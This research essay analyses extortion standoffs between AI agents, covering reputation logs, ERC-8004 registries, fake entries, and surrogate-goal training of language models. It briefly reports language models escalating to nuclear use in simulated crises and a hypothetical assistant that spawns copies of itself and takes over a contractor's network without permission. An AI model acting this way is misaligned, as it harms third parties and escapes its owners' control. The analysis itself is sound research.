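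Payne also concludes, from games that models played against themselves, that two opponents who find each other credible can escalate faster. Claude against Claude, with high credibility on both sides, ended in seven turns. GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 also had high credibility on both sides, but that game lasted 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it might use nuclear weapons. Gemini against Gemini had low credibility and reached the nuclear level on the first turn. With only one game per model, differences between the models explain these results at least as well as credibility does.

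Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm conclusions and expected newer models to soon replace the three tested, which has since happened. The change could matter a lot, because Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive versions, while cooperation among Google's models rose. The games are still useful evidence that language models can reason about weakness and resolve much as strategists do, so both the hopeful and the pessimistic predictions are possible.

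### A test that would answer the question

No published experiment seems to have put language models in extortion standoffs where they can see how each agent has behaved towards others. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 threat scenarios, but these test whether a model responds the same way to two kinds of threat.

A direct test could use the payoffs of the running example and pair threateners with targets at random in each round. One group of agents would see no record, a second a one-sided record, and a third a two-sided record. Each round would have a 95% chance of being followed by another, so the game would last 20 rounds on average and the agents would not know in advance which round was the last.

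The number of fights depends on three decisions:

chance of a fight = (chance of a threat) × (chance that the target refuses) × (chance that the threatener follows through)

A record lowers the first number if it deters threats, but it may raise the other two if it makes agents protect their reputations. The experiment would have to measure all three, as the following invented results for 1,000 meetings illustrate.

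| | No record | One-sided record | Two-sided record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats made | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Concessions | 350 | 80 | 180 |
| Refusals | 150 | 120 | 120 |
| Threats carried out | 30 | 12 | 72 |
| Lost by targets | 4,250 | 1,100 | 3,600 |
| Gained by threateners | 3,050 | 620 | 720 |
| Total loss | 1,200 | 480 | 2,880 |

In this example, the two-sided record prevents 40% of threats and leaves targets better off than no record, but it more than doubles the total loss. An experimenter who counted only threats would call it a success. The test would also need to be large because fights are rare. With 100 meetings in each group, the expected numbers of fights would be about 3, 1 and 7, and chance could easily change their order.

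#### Separating the causes

The experimenter could assign histories at random, which a researcher comparing ransomware victims who paid with those who refused cannot do. Threateners would see targets with identical descriptions, except that one had paid last time, another had refused and a third had no entries. Any difference in how often they were threatened would then come from how the models responded to the record. Targets could also face threateners that had followed through on past threats or backed down.

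An experimenter could test whether agents protect their own records by telling half of them that later opponents will see what they do and the other half that nobody will. If targets in the first half refuse more often, or threateners follow through more often, the audience is the cause. Adding a known last round would show whether this behaviour stops once a reputation is no longer useful, as Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation did.

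Payne's experiment shows why the wording of the instructions matters. They should state the payoffs and the aim of earning as many points as possible, without suggesting that backing down looks weak. Some runs should present the same payoffs as an ordinary business dispute, since models may recognise a famous game from their training. Tewolde and colleagues suspect such recognition is one reason their models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

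Two more versions of the experiment would test parts of the theory. In the first, the experimenter would instruct a tenth of the targets never to pay, to see whether the other targets imitate them and whether threateners then leave both groups alone. In the second, threateners would choose among several targets instead of meeting one at random, to see whether a record reduces extortion overall or shifts it towards agents that have paid before.

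## Can one AI agent's record tell others what to expect?

The theory so far assumes that each party has a single history of its own. This fits a gang or a government fairly well. But a developer can run thousands of copies of a language model at once, for different owners, and replace them all overnight. One copy's record can therefore shape what others expect from the rest, and it can become useless when the model is replaced.

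### Copies that share a reputation

A threatener that sees one copy pay may expect the others to pay too. Suppose a threatener demands 10 from a lone agent, and yielding would lead to an average of 0.5 further demands of the same size. The agent loses 15 by yielding and 25 by resisting, so it yields. Now suppose the agent is one of 40 copies, and readers of the log take its payment as a sign that all of them will pay. If each copy can then expect 0.5 further demands, yielding loses the copies 210 in total, compared with 25 for resisting.

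The last column of the table gives the smallest demand worth resisting if later demands are the same size as the present one.

| Copies | Extra demands after one concession | Total loss from yielding to a demand of 10 | Smallest demand worth resisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 60 | 4.2 |
| 40 | 20 | 210 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 5,010 | 0.05 |

Copies can also build a reputation for resisting with much smaller losses. If 40 unrelated agents each had to refuse seven times, the maximum calculated earlier for a 1-in-1,000 chance of commitment, they would lose 7,000 in total, or 175 each. If readers are sure that 40 copies are either all committed or all uncommitted, seven refusals in total protect the whole group, at a loss of about 4 per copy. The group's reputation also protects a new copy from its first day.

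Under a two-sided record, threateners also have more to protect. A lone threatener follows through if backing down would lose it more than 1.5 later payments. If it is one of 40 copies, a loss of 0.04 payments per copy is enough, because the copies together lose 1.6. Shared histories should therefore make threats against well-known models rarer, but when copies of two such models get into a standoff, each side would lose too much by giving way in almost any dispute.

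These sums matter only if the decision-maker cares about all the copies. A developer that trains its model never to pay might care about them all, and a firm that runs all 40 would. The owner of a single copy loses only 15 by yielding, so they pay, and the other 39 owners lose a total of 195.

### The weakest link

*Reputation and Cooperation in Defense* (Hugh-Jones and Zultan, 2012) models a similar conflict of interest in human groups. An attacker strikes a random member of a group, and another random member can help the victim at some loss to itself. The attacker gains less if the victim gets help. Members of a few groups always help, while members of the rest help only when it is in their own interest. The attacker can't see which kind of group it faces, but it can see whether earlier victims got help. After each attack it can stay or move to another group, but it can attack any one group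 only a limited number of times.

If that maximum is high enough, the attacker leaves as soon as it sees one victim get help. If it sees one victim go without, the whole group loses its reputation for always helping. Nobody helps later victims, because helping can no longer drive the attacker away, and it keeps attacking until it reaches the maximum.

This fragility also holds the group together. Members can't leave the job to the others, because a single lapse ends the protection for everyone, including the member who lapsed. When the attacks could go on for a long time, a member helps if its own loss is below

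δ/(1 − δ) × A/n

where n is the size of the group and δ is the weight of each round relative to the one before. With 100 members and δ = 0.99, members will accept almost as large a loss to protect somebody else as they would to prevent one attack on themselves.

The formula applies to the running example if refusing to pay counts as the helpful act. A copy that refuses loses 15 more than one that yields, and each later demand takes 10 from a random copy. With δ = 0.99, a refusal saves the group 990 in total, but an owner that counts only its own share refuses only if there are 66 copies or fewer, so a thousand separate owners would each pay.

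The incentive shrinks because the attacker strikes one member at a time, so each member of a larger group is attacked less often. If an extorter could threaten every copy in every round, which is plausible for software, each owner would have the full 990 to protect.

Another weakness of large groups is that some member will eventually yield. If each copy yields to one threat in a hundred, the group has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 threats without a concession. Hugh-Jones and Zultan argue that occasional lapses by reliable groups wouldn't change their main result much, since a lapse would still be strong evidence that a group is unreliable. That is a problem for a popular model, which might have thousands of owners giving it different instructions.

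### Who belongs to the group

Copies resemble each other to some extent. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found that related models share habits. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 reacted to losing at rock-paper-scissors in the same way more than 70% of the time. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "strategic fingerprints" of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, though these shifted somewhat with the setting. Both papers used models that are now old, and neither tested threats. An owner's instruction never to pay could easily matter more than a habit shared by related models.

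People may generalise much further than this evidence supports. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had 684 people read about a named assistant, described as either an AI or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind at work. Readers then thought worse of AIs in general if the assistant was an AI, but not of humans in general if it was human. The experiment measured moral opinions, not forecasts about extortion, but it suggests that one AI agent's concession could affect how people treat unrelated agents.

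Whoever runs the log would have to decide which agents share a record, and the agents' software doesn't determine the answer. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) simulates 16 route-planning agents and 16 exact copies under three sets of rules. The agents did the same work at the same times in all three runs, but the copies counted as new participants in one, temporary workers without their own accounts in another, and successors that shared duties with their originals in the third. A confrontation log could likewise give a copy a blank record, enter its conduct under the original's name, or keep one record for the original and its copies.

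*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" identity, which connects an AI's actions to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out a lasting agent with stable goals. A confrontation log needs both, because the owner bears the loss of 25 if a threatener follows through, while the model and its instructions determine whether the agent holds out.

### When the record goes out of date

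An update can undo a reputation for every copy at once. In the earlier example with 300 targets, a single refusal made further threats unprofitable. If the developer announces a new version and threateners treat it as having no record, threats against every copy become profitable again on the same day.

The fear of a sudden change between versions is reasonable, because Affonso's results showed that cooperation can nearly vanish from one version of a small model to the next. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* also found that models trained to reason at length played differently from related models.

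Updates also reduce what an agent gains by protecting its record. In the endless series of demands described earlier, a target should resist if it gives each standoff more than 0.6 times the weight of the one before. If an update might wipe the record between standoffs, the target should multiply that weight by the chance that the record survives. A patient target with a weight of 0.95 and a 60% chance of keeping its record gets 0.57, so it should give in. Frequent updates therefore weaken deterrence, but they also weaken the motive to fight over something small.

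The owner of an agent that once gave in can update it to a version that refuses. Readers of the record who believe in the change have no reason to hold the old concession against the new version. But every owner in this position would want to claim such a change, so readers have reason to doubt it.

Readers of an agent's record often can't tell whether the agent has changed. One public register of AI agents, ERC-8004, stores its entries on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that anyone can read. An AI developer on its official discussion thread pointed out that an agent's signature doesn't include its language model, although agents can behave very differently depending on the model. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) similarly criticizes identity schemes in general because they mostly attach a label from outside without tying it to the model that is running.

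A standoff changes when an agent gets a new principal, even if its software stays the same. A firm that can absorb a loss of 25 may sell its agent to one that can't, and the second firm should pay where the first refused. Under ERC-8004, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer along with its history. Another participant in the *ERC-8004* thread objected that the ratings don't guarantee how the agent will behave after a sale. A long record of refusals could even be sold, and the most eager buyers would be agents that can't afford to refuse. According to *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), researchers haven't yet fully worked out how to bind user, code and responsibility together in a way that others can verify.

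### Reading the policy instead of the history

An agent's record may describe an earlier version of it, so others could instead inspect its current policy, meaning the AI model and instructions that determine how it responds to threats. In Hugh-Jones and Zultan's model, attackers test groups only because they can't see what kind of group they face. If they could, they would leave reliable groups alone from the start.

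In the earlier example of 300 targets, 100 of them committed, it took 200 fights to fill in the log. If threateners can read the targets' policies, they skip the 100 committed targets and collect 10 from each of the other 200 without a fight. But the uncommitted targets can no longer pass as committed, and they lose the protection that Milgrom and Roberts's bluffers had while threateners were unsure what the others knew.

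Those 200 owners would then have a strong reason to change their agents' instructions to "never pay". This would protect them as long as threateners read the policy first and adapt to it. But threateners could also publish policies, and a policy of "always follow through" would give any target that had not yet committed a reason to pay. Whoever commits first has the advantage, as with Clifton's driver who throws out the steering wheel, but if both sides commit before either has read the other's policy, they fight.

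More flexible policies have a different problem. If an agent's instructions are to pay any demand below 40% of the threatened harm, a threatener that reads them will ask for 39% or threaten more harm. From a log, threateners would learn such a limit only gradually, through a series of payments and refusals.

Records of past behaviour would still be useful if agents could inspect each other's instructions, because instructions don't fully determine what a language model does. In Payne's simulated crises, GPT-5.2 was restrained until a deadline approached, and nobody could have learned this by reading its instructions. A reader also has to be sure that the published policy is the one in use. According to its specification, Ethereum's *ERC-8004* can show that a registration file belongs to an agent, but can't guarantee that the capabilities advertised in the file work or are harmless. *Who is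 the 'I' in AI?* proposes checking fingerprints of the model and its behaviour, its cryptographic identity, and the chain of people responsible for it. If these checks worked, a reader could learn from the policy what an agent's current version is supposed to do, and compare that with its record since the last update.

### What the existing registries hold

ERC-8004 is the closest thing to a public record of AI agents. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it in *ERC-8004* as a way for agents from different organisations to find and trust each other. It has been running on Ethereum since January 2026, but *AgentValve* (2026) still calls it a proposed standard. It defines three registries, for identities, client feedback, and independent checks of an agent's work.

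In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every entry on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 pieces of feedback, but nobody had yet deployed the registry of independent checks. Most registrations were placeholders, and only 3% to 15% of agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

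A piece of feedback is a number with up to two labels for what the number measures, and sometimes a link to a longer file. The writer can choose any labels. Common ones cover trust, quality, response time, whether the agent is reachable, and the risk of dealing with it. None of the labels Xiong and colleagues report is about threats, whether they were carried out, or concessions.

An agent could invent a label such as "yielded", but other readers might not know what it meant. Even existing labels cause confusion. Some reviewers use "reachable" as a yes-or-no mark and others as a rating, while some scores labelled "review" use a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one. A label for resistance would presumably be harder to agree on, since agents would also have to agree on what counts as a threat.

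Related schemes record other things:

- Cronian and Johnson (2026), in *ERC-8126*, define checks on an agent's token, media, code, web application and wallet.
- Bryan (2025), in *ERC-8107*, proposes a registry of how far agents trust each other, on a scale of four levels.
- A registry called KnowThat.ai lists who created an agent and who authorised it to act, according to sphelps, in *From Social Brains to Agent Societies*.

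These would help a confrontation log identify the parties, but none of them describes a dispute. Online platforms may well hold private logs that would show threats between agents, but no public registry of standoffs seems to exist.

Others could learn little from a good general rating about how an agent handles a standoff. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that an agent's reputation has to be specific to the task, because an agent that reviews code well may be poor at creative writing. Similarly, a reliable supplier could be quick to pay an extorter, and its high rating might even attract threats by making it look like a reasonable business.

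### How entries can mislead

#### New identities

An agent with an embarrassing record can start again under another name. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can either keep its good reputation or exploit it by cheating once and then restart from a worse position. When the agent loses little by restarting and can rebuild trust quickly, the fear of losing its reputation may not keep it honest. An extorter known for carrying out its threats could exploit that reputation by making one very large demand that it does not intend to enforce.

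Targets would use new names to hide past concessions, and this would hurt agents that really are new. Suppose 100 new agents join, and half of them would pay if threatened. As in the earlier example, threateners then do better to leave strangers alone. If 50 known payers also return under new names, two-thirds of the strangers would pay, and threateners would gain about 1.7 per threat on average. The 50 new agents that refuse to pay would then face threats because other agents had hidden their records.

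#### Staged fights

A refusal is evidence of resolve because the target risks a real loss by refusing. If one owner controls both agents, the owner can stage a standoff in which nobody loses anything. When any agent can add a refusal to its record at almost no risk, committed and uncommitted agents will all have one, and a reader's estimate stays at 1/3.

Xiong and colleagues found that reviews on ERC-8004 are already cheap to post, with a median fee between $0.003 and $0.055, depending on the blockchain. They also traced where reviewers got their first funds, and flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as possible participants in coordinated campaigns. On two of the three blockchains, removing the flagged reviewers' feedback left more than three-quarters of rated agents with no reviews. Sharing a funder doesn't prove coordination, since one wallet might fund unrelated users, but many of the flagged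 groups also reused scores and labels across many agents.

#### False and missing reports

Any account except those of an agent's owner and authorised operators can post feedback about the agent, without proof that the account ever dealt with it. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain includes no evidence of a payment or a task. The registry's built-in summary is a simple average, and the scores that accounts post can be enormous. Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single false entry could therefore cut the score of the most-reviewed agent, which has 1,552 reviews, from 99.9 to zero.

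An earlier draft of the ERC-8004 specification let clients post feedback only if the rated agent had given permission in advance. This rule would make false reports harder, but in a confrontation log it would let extorters block their victims' reports.

A false concession could do more damage than a false rating. In the models, one concession is enough to ruin a reputation, and copies that share a record would all suffer from the same false entry. Readers can partly protect themselves by allowing for errors. Suppose a target has refused three times, so readers put the probability that it is committed at 80%, and a concession then appears in the log. If such entries appear falsely for 10% of committed targets and truthfully for 50% of the others, the estimate falls only to 44%, which is still enough to deter a threat in the running example. Allowing for errors would also protect targets that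 really did concede, so targets would have less reason to resist.

A target that has actually paid would rather hide it. If a published concession would attract two more demands of 10, silence is worth up to 20 to the target, and the threatener can charge for it. An open log therefore lets the threatener make a new threat, to publish the last payment, and it loses almost nothing by carrying that threat out. Hidden concessions would make targets look more resolute than they are.

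#### Unclear fault

Arbel and colleagues imagine a household that asks its AI assistant to speed up the internet connection. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, the rest insist that they followed the owner's settings, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the change.

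A confrontation log would run into similar cases. If a target refuses a demand and its servers fail the next day, the threatener may have carried out its threat, but a fault or somebody else's attack could equally be the cause. The usual incentive to deny responsibility may be reversed here, because a threatener that wants a reputation for following through would gain by claiming the failure and would avoid the loss of 15 that a real attack would bring.

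## Which kinds of record might deter threats without raising the stakes?

An open log raises the stakes of a standoff because an agent that loses now also stands to lose later. Whoever runs the log can change this by choosing what it records, as can owners by choosing what their agents care about.

The table compares an open log with four alternatives, assuming that a public concession attracts two further demands of 10. When the log lists threats, 20 trading partners each stop dealings worth 0.6 to the threatener. A surrogate goal gives threateners something harmless to threaten.

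| Design | Target loses by yielding | Target loses if the threatener follows through | Threatener gains if the target yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open log of answers | 30 | 25 | 10 |
| Log that leaves out concessions | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| Log of threats only | 10 | 25 | −2 |
| Log of threats and reasons | 10 | 25 | −2 for an extorter, 10 for a creditor collecting a debt |
| Open log of answers, target has a surrogate goal | 30 | 0 | 10 |

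### Leaving out concessions

If nobody else can read about a payment, N falls to zero, so a target that believes the threat pays 10 and avoids the fight.

Governments have settled dangerous disputes this way. In October 1962, President Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba, and his forces prepared to attack. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev publicly asked the United States to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey in return. Kennedy's brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would be removed within a few months if Moscow kept the arrangement secret. Khrushchev announced the next day that he was withdrawing his missiles. The Jupiters left Turkey by April 1963, and American officials denied for years that they had made a trade.

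The Jupiter missiles were becoming obsolete, so giving them up was a small loss. But giving them up publicly, under pressure, might have convinced allies and rivals that the United States would trade away other countries' defences. Keeping the concession secret avoided most of that damage.

Shuhei Kurizaki, a political scientist, made a more general case for private diplomacy in 2007. Other scholars had argued that leaders should make threats in public, because leaders who would lose face at home by abandoning a threat are more likely to carry it out. Kurizaki pointed out that publicity also makes it harder for the other side's leader to give way. A private threat binds the threatener less, but it lets the target back down without a domestic backlash, so it can work as well as a public one.

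Companies that face many similar lawsuits often settle on condition that the claimant keeps the terms secret, so that later claimants can't use the amount as their opening demand.

#### Why extortion pays again

These arrangements also make it easier to settle with extorters. A log that lists refusals but not concessions makes strangers, the agents with no entries, more attractive to threaten. Suppose that 100 agents always pay, another 100 always refuse, and threateners have tested 50 of each. The log lists the 50 who refused. Of the 150 agents with no entries, 100 would pay, so threatening strangers becomes profitable, as it did when known payers returned under new names.

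A payment kept secret from others is also still known to the agent that received it. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models medieval merchants who relied on a private judge to keep a list of cheats. The judge could demand a bribe from an honest trader by threatening to list him, and no other merchant would hear about it. Even so, there is an equilibrium in which every trader refuses, because each expects the judge to demand more from anyone who has paid once. Asking for a bribe would then only lose the judge the refuser's fees, so he doesn't ask.

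In the running example, two more visits from the same threatener would raise the loss from yielding back to 30. Hiding concessions therefore lowers the stakes mainly between agents that are unlikely to meet again. In Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's dispute data, part of the added risk after yielding also came from the same opponent, and secrecy couldn't have removed that part.

People can also draw the wrong lesson from a record that hides a concession. The public record of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis showed an American threat followed by a Soviet retreat. Leslie Gelb, a former American official, argued in 2012 that this version of events had made later American leaders too suspicious of compromise.

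A defender of secrecy could reply that a log need not treat every settlement alike. Since 1990, Florida has restricted secret settlements that would conceal a public hazard, but it lets companies keep other terms confidential. A log could similarly show that somebody had threatened a target but hide what the target gave up.

### Recording threats instead of answers

A log that lists only threats protects targets if its readers act on it. Let M now be the number of partners that deal with the threatener, and let k be the value to the threatener of each partner's dealings. If all of them stop dealing with a recorded threatener, a threat gains it at most 10 and loses it Mk, so the threat is a net loss once Mk exceeds 10, even if the target is certain to yield. If the target yields with probability p, a bluff has an expected loss when Mk exceeds 10p, so an Mk of 5 is enough to deter a bluffer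 that expects the target to yield less than half the time.

This design also removes both sides' reasons to fight for an audience. A target loses only 10 by yielding, because later threateners can't see whether it yielded. A threatener has no reason to spend 15 on following through after a refusal, because later targets can't see whether it did. An agent could still lose face by holding back, the motive in Long's model, but only if readers took a clean record as a sign of weakness.

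The boycott destroys value if partners have to use it. With 20 partners and k = 0.6, the threatener loses 12. If each partner was also earning 0.6, the partners lose another 12 in total, so the boycott destroys 24. Without the log, if threateners always follow through, a threat that 70% of targets would give in to destroys 12 on average. The boycott is therefore worthwhile overall if it prevents more than two threats for each one it punishes.

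Each partner, however, would rather leave the boycott to the others. In this example, the boycott still deters threats if three partners ignore the log, which leaves a sanction of 10.2, but not if four do.

#### How merchants might have paid for sanctions

Milgrom and colleagues show how a community of self-interested traders can solve this problem. Before each deal, both traders pay the judge to find out whether the other has any unpaid damages on record. They trade honestly only if neither has. A trader who is cheated can complain to the judge, for a fee, and the judge awards damages. Nobody can force the cheat to pay, but the judge records any unpaid damages, and other traders then refuse to deal with him.

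Merchants have a reason to consult the judge because he hears complaints only from traders who consulted him beforehand, and a trader who can't complain can expect his partner to cheat him. Victims have a reason to complain as long as the award is worth more than the fee. Merchants lose nothing by shunning a listed trader, since they couldn't get an honest deal from him anyway. In a simpler version without a judge, merchants also punish anyone who fails to punish a cheat.

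The award must be large enough to make cheating unprofitable but small enough that the cheat would rather pay it than leave. The same reasoning applies to extortion. Suppose the threatener earns 2 from each honest deal, pays 0.5 each time to look up its partner, and weights each round at 0.9 times the one before. Its future dealings are worth 1.5 × 0.9/0.1 = 13.5. An award between 10 and 13.5 makes extortion unprofitable and is still worth paying. If the weight falls to 0.85, future dealings are worth only 8.5, and no award does both.

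The system can work even when it is expensive to use. In Milgrom and colleagues' most demanding example, cheating earns seven times as much as an honest deal, a lookup costs a third of the profit from an honest deal, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of any payment is lost in transfer. Traders still stay honest if they give each round at least 0.9 times the weight of the one before. In equilibrium, nobody cheats or complains, so lookups are the only ongoing cost, and they would presumably cost software agents very little.

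Paying damages also restores a trader's standing, so it again has partners to lose if it makes another threat. Under a permanent boycott, an extorter has already lost all its partners and loses nothing more by making a second threat.

#### Did the fairs really work this way?

The model was inspired by the Champagne fairs, which dominated European trade for much of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. But Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions enforced contracts there and that no private or merchant-run system did. They attribute both the fairs' success and their decline to the policies of the public authorities.

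This removes the model's best-known historical support but doesn't refute its logic. Milgrom and colleagues describe the model as a stylised account that isn't set in any particular place. They expect state enforcement to be cheaper once trade is large enough, because a state can seize a cheat's property without keeping every merchant informed. An AI agent's owner may likewise be easier to fine than to boycott, if somebody can identify the owner.

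Sanctions that depend on one community also have a weakness, since a merchant could cheat at a smaller fair and return to Champagne with his standing intact. An extorter could do the same if platforms kept separate logs, and an extorter that creates a new agent for each threat has no partners to lose. A platform could require a deposit of more than 10 from each new agent and keep it after a proven extortion, but this would make it harder for small owners to join.

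#### Sanctions that pay for themselves

Punishers might also be willing to act if they profit from it. On Yasawa Island in Fiji, villagers damage the reputation of anyone who persistently fails to help with communal work. Somebody, often with an old grudge, may then steal the person's crops, and the community ignores the theft. In *How Exploitation Launched Human Cooperation*, Bhui, Chudek and Henrich base a model on this practice, in which exploiting someone ruins the exploiter's reputation only if the victim was in good standing.

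The system can keep order only if victims lose more than exploiters gain. Otherwise, an agent that robs everyone does not lose overall, even if everyone robs it. The running example just fails this condition, because a successful demand moves 10 from one agent to the other. Mistakes make things worse, because observers who wrongly think an agent has exploited a neighbour expose an innocent agent to theft.

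Letting agents extort known extorters would lead to more threats, and some of the extorters would fight back. Boycotting known extorters requires more of the agents that enforce the boycott, but it gives them no reason to hope that another agent misbehaves.

#### How many entries to forgive

If records can contain errors, agents need to tolerate some recorded defections. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) studies a population whose members meet at random and see only how often each has defected. Each cooperative act has a small chance of being recorded as a defection. Two players cooperate if both have fewer than K recorded defections, and otherwise both defect.

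K can't be too low, because almost every agent that lives long enough will collect K false entries. If 1% of an agent's peaceful dealings are wrongly recorded as threats, it will have about ten false entries after 1,000 dealings. But K also can't be too high, because an agent with a clean record could then safely make several threats. Letting good conduct repair a record doesn't raise the maximum level of cooperation in the model.

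Even the best choice of K works only in some games. Defecting must be considerably more tempting against a defector than against a cooperator. This record counts every defection, including a refusal to cooperate with a known defector, so players close to the limit would otherwise be tempted to keep cooperating with defectors to protect their own records. If g is the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator and l is the extra gain from defecting against a defector, both measured relative to the gain from mutual cooperation, then cooperation requires g < l/(1 + l). For example, the condition holds if g is 0.5 and l is 2.5, and up to 71% of players can then cooperate when lives are long and errors rare.

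Other assumptions can reverse this result. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) finds that players with lifespans of intermediate length can sustain some cooperation only when defecting is more tempting against a cooperator than against a defector. The paper also finds that the highest possible level of cooperation doesn't rise or fall steadily with lifespan. Because a small change in the game can decide whether a rule works, designers of a log for AI agents would have to test the rule in their own setting.

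### Recording the reasons

If a log of threats also listed a supplier that refuses to ship to non-payers, that supplier would lose 12 in dealings by collecting a debt of 10. Partners that boycott an extorter might also be listed, since they withhold something until the extorter changes its behaviour. The log therefore has to record why each agent acted.

*Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) compares records that contain only a player's own actions with records that also show how each partner behaved towards that player. eBay's ratings are an example of the simpler kind. On Airbnb, a user can also look up the feedback a partner has left about others, which helps the user interpret the feedback that partner has received.

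If players live long and errors are rare, records with this added context can support any action that leaves everybody better off than the worst outcome their opponents could force on them. With the simpler records, a player who defects against a cheat suffers the same penalty as one who defects against an honest partner, and in some games this rules out cooperation entirely. The log needs to include what the immediate partner did, but not what that partner's earlier partners had done.

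The simpler records also work for certain punishments. Clark and colleagues show that, roughly, readers don't have to distinguish justified punishments from unjustified ones if nobody would gain by using the punishment against a well-behaved partner. A boycott usually meets this condition, since refusing a good customer loses money. Retaliatory demands don't, because an agent would gain by collecting 10 from anybody.

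The most useful context to record about a threat might be whether the threatener had an independent reason to do what it threatened, as the supplier does and an extorter doesn't. A log could record how much the threatener would have gained from the harmful act if the target had never heard the demand. But outsiders may not know this, and extorters would claim to have had good reasons. Staged disputes and false reports already distort ordinary ratings, and they could distort the recorded reasons too.

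#### When readers disagree about the same entry

Even accurate reasons won't help if readers value different things. In *Culture Clash*, Fouka and Schläpfer (2022) contrast two ways communities use reputation. In a culture of honour, people look at whether someone punishes those who wrong them, and anyone who doesn't looks weak. In other communities, people look at whether someone cooperates, and they avoid those who don't.

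An entry showing that a target refused a demand and then attacked the threatener's servers would reassure the first kind of reader and alarm the second. An entry showing that the target let an offence pass would have the opposite effect.

In the model, strangers meet in pairs. Each can cooperate, defect or avoid the encounter, and afterwards each can punish the other at some loss to itself. Either kind of reputation can sustain cooperation within a group or between two groups that use the same kind. When the groups differ, members of the honour group always defect against outsiders, because the outsiders don't punish them and their own group cares only whether somebody punishes. The outsiders don't punish because they have no need to protect a reputation for punishing. If they can avoid these encounters, they do.

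Sharing records between the groups doesn't solve the problem. It lets members of the honour group see who in the other group is cooperative, but gives them no reason to cooperate. Cooperation between the groups is half as common as it would be between two honour groups.

Fouka and Schläpfer test the idea with folklore, using the share of a society's traditional stories that involve revenge or punishment as a rough measure of how much it relies on honour. Second-generation immigrants in Europe were more likely to say they belonged to a group that faces discrimination if their family's country of origin differed from the host country on this measure. Among ethnic groups in Africa and Asia, a one standard deviation increase in the difference was associated with a 0.25 standard deviation increase in the probability of conflict between the government and a rebel group.

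The evidence is suggestive, though old stories measure how people judge each other today only indirectly. The results hold after controlling for many other cultural differences, including how common stories about violence are in general, but the groups could still differ in unmeasured ways.

Storing more information in a log wouldn't be enough to fix the failure in Fouka and Schläpfer's model, because the failure comes from what each group rewards. The model assumes that a group can keep track of only one kind of information, whereas a log could store both and give agents from both communities everything they wanted to know. But a platform would still have to publish one standard for what counts as extortion and apply the sanction itself, or get its members to apply it. Members might still judge each other differently, but an extorter would lose the same dealings no matter who its victim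 was.

### Giving threateners something harmless to threaten

A surrogate goal changes what happens when a threatener follows through, whereas the other designs change what readers see. In the earlier example, Bob could instruct his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on advertisements against him. Alice can then threaten to burn the money. If Bob's agent gives in, she gets what she wanted, as before. If it refuses and she follows through, she loses $100 and Bob loses nothing.

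This works only if Bob's agent responds to both threats in the same way. If it does, Alice is no worse off using the harmless one. An agent instructed never to pay would protect Bob differently, by removing Alice's chance of success.

In the running example, suppose that 70% of targets yield and threateners always follow through. The table gives the average result per threat.

| | Ordinary threat | Surrogate threat |
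|---|---|---|
| Threatener | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Target's owner | −14.5 | −7 |
| Total loss | 12 | 4.5 |

The surrogate doesn't deter threats, because the threatener's gain stays the same, but it lowers the stakes of those threats. If two agents fight to protect their records, as in the earlier example where M and N are both 2, they would destroy 15 instead of 40, and the threatener would bear the whole loss.

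#### Teaching the goal to a language model

Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways of giving a language model such a goal:

- They explained the idea in the model's instructions.
- They trained the model further on examples in which it responded to surrogate threats as it normally would to ordinary ones.
- They split the task into steps. The model first decided whether a message contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as the equivalent ordinary threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version. It did each step without seeing the text of the others, so it didn't know at the last step that the original threat was harmless.
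- They used the same steps with a model that had received extra training in rewriting threats.

Each of the 101 scenarios came in an ordinary version, a surrogate version and a pointless version. In the pointless version, the threatener promised to do something that nobody cared about. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours about him or to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often the model would give in.

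Further training brought the responses to the two kinds of threat closest together. The stepwise method did nearly as well, and the simple instructions did much worse. The ranking was the same for all models tested.

The stepwise method had the fewest side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, to check that models wouldn't start opposing burning money in general. The stepwise method changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for further training and more than 10% for simple instructions when the model answered without reasoning first. Simple instructions also lowered some models' scores on general tests. Claude 3 Opus did noticeably worse, apparently because it refused to answer more often.

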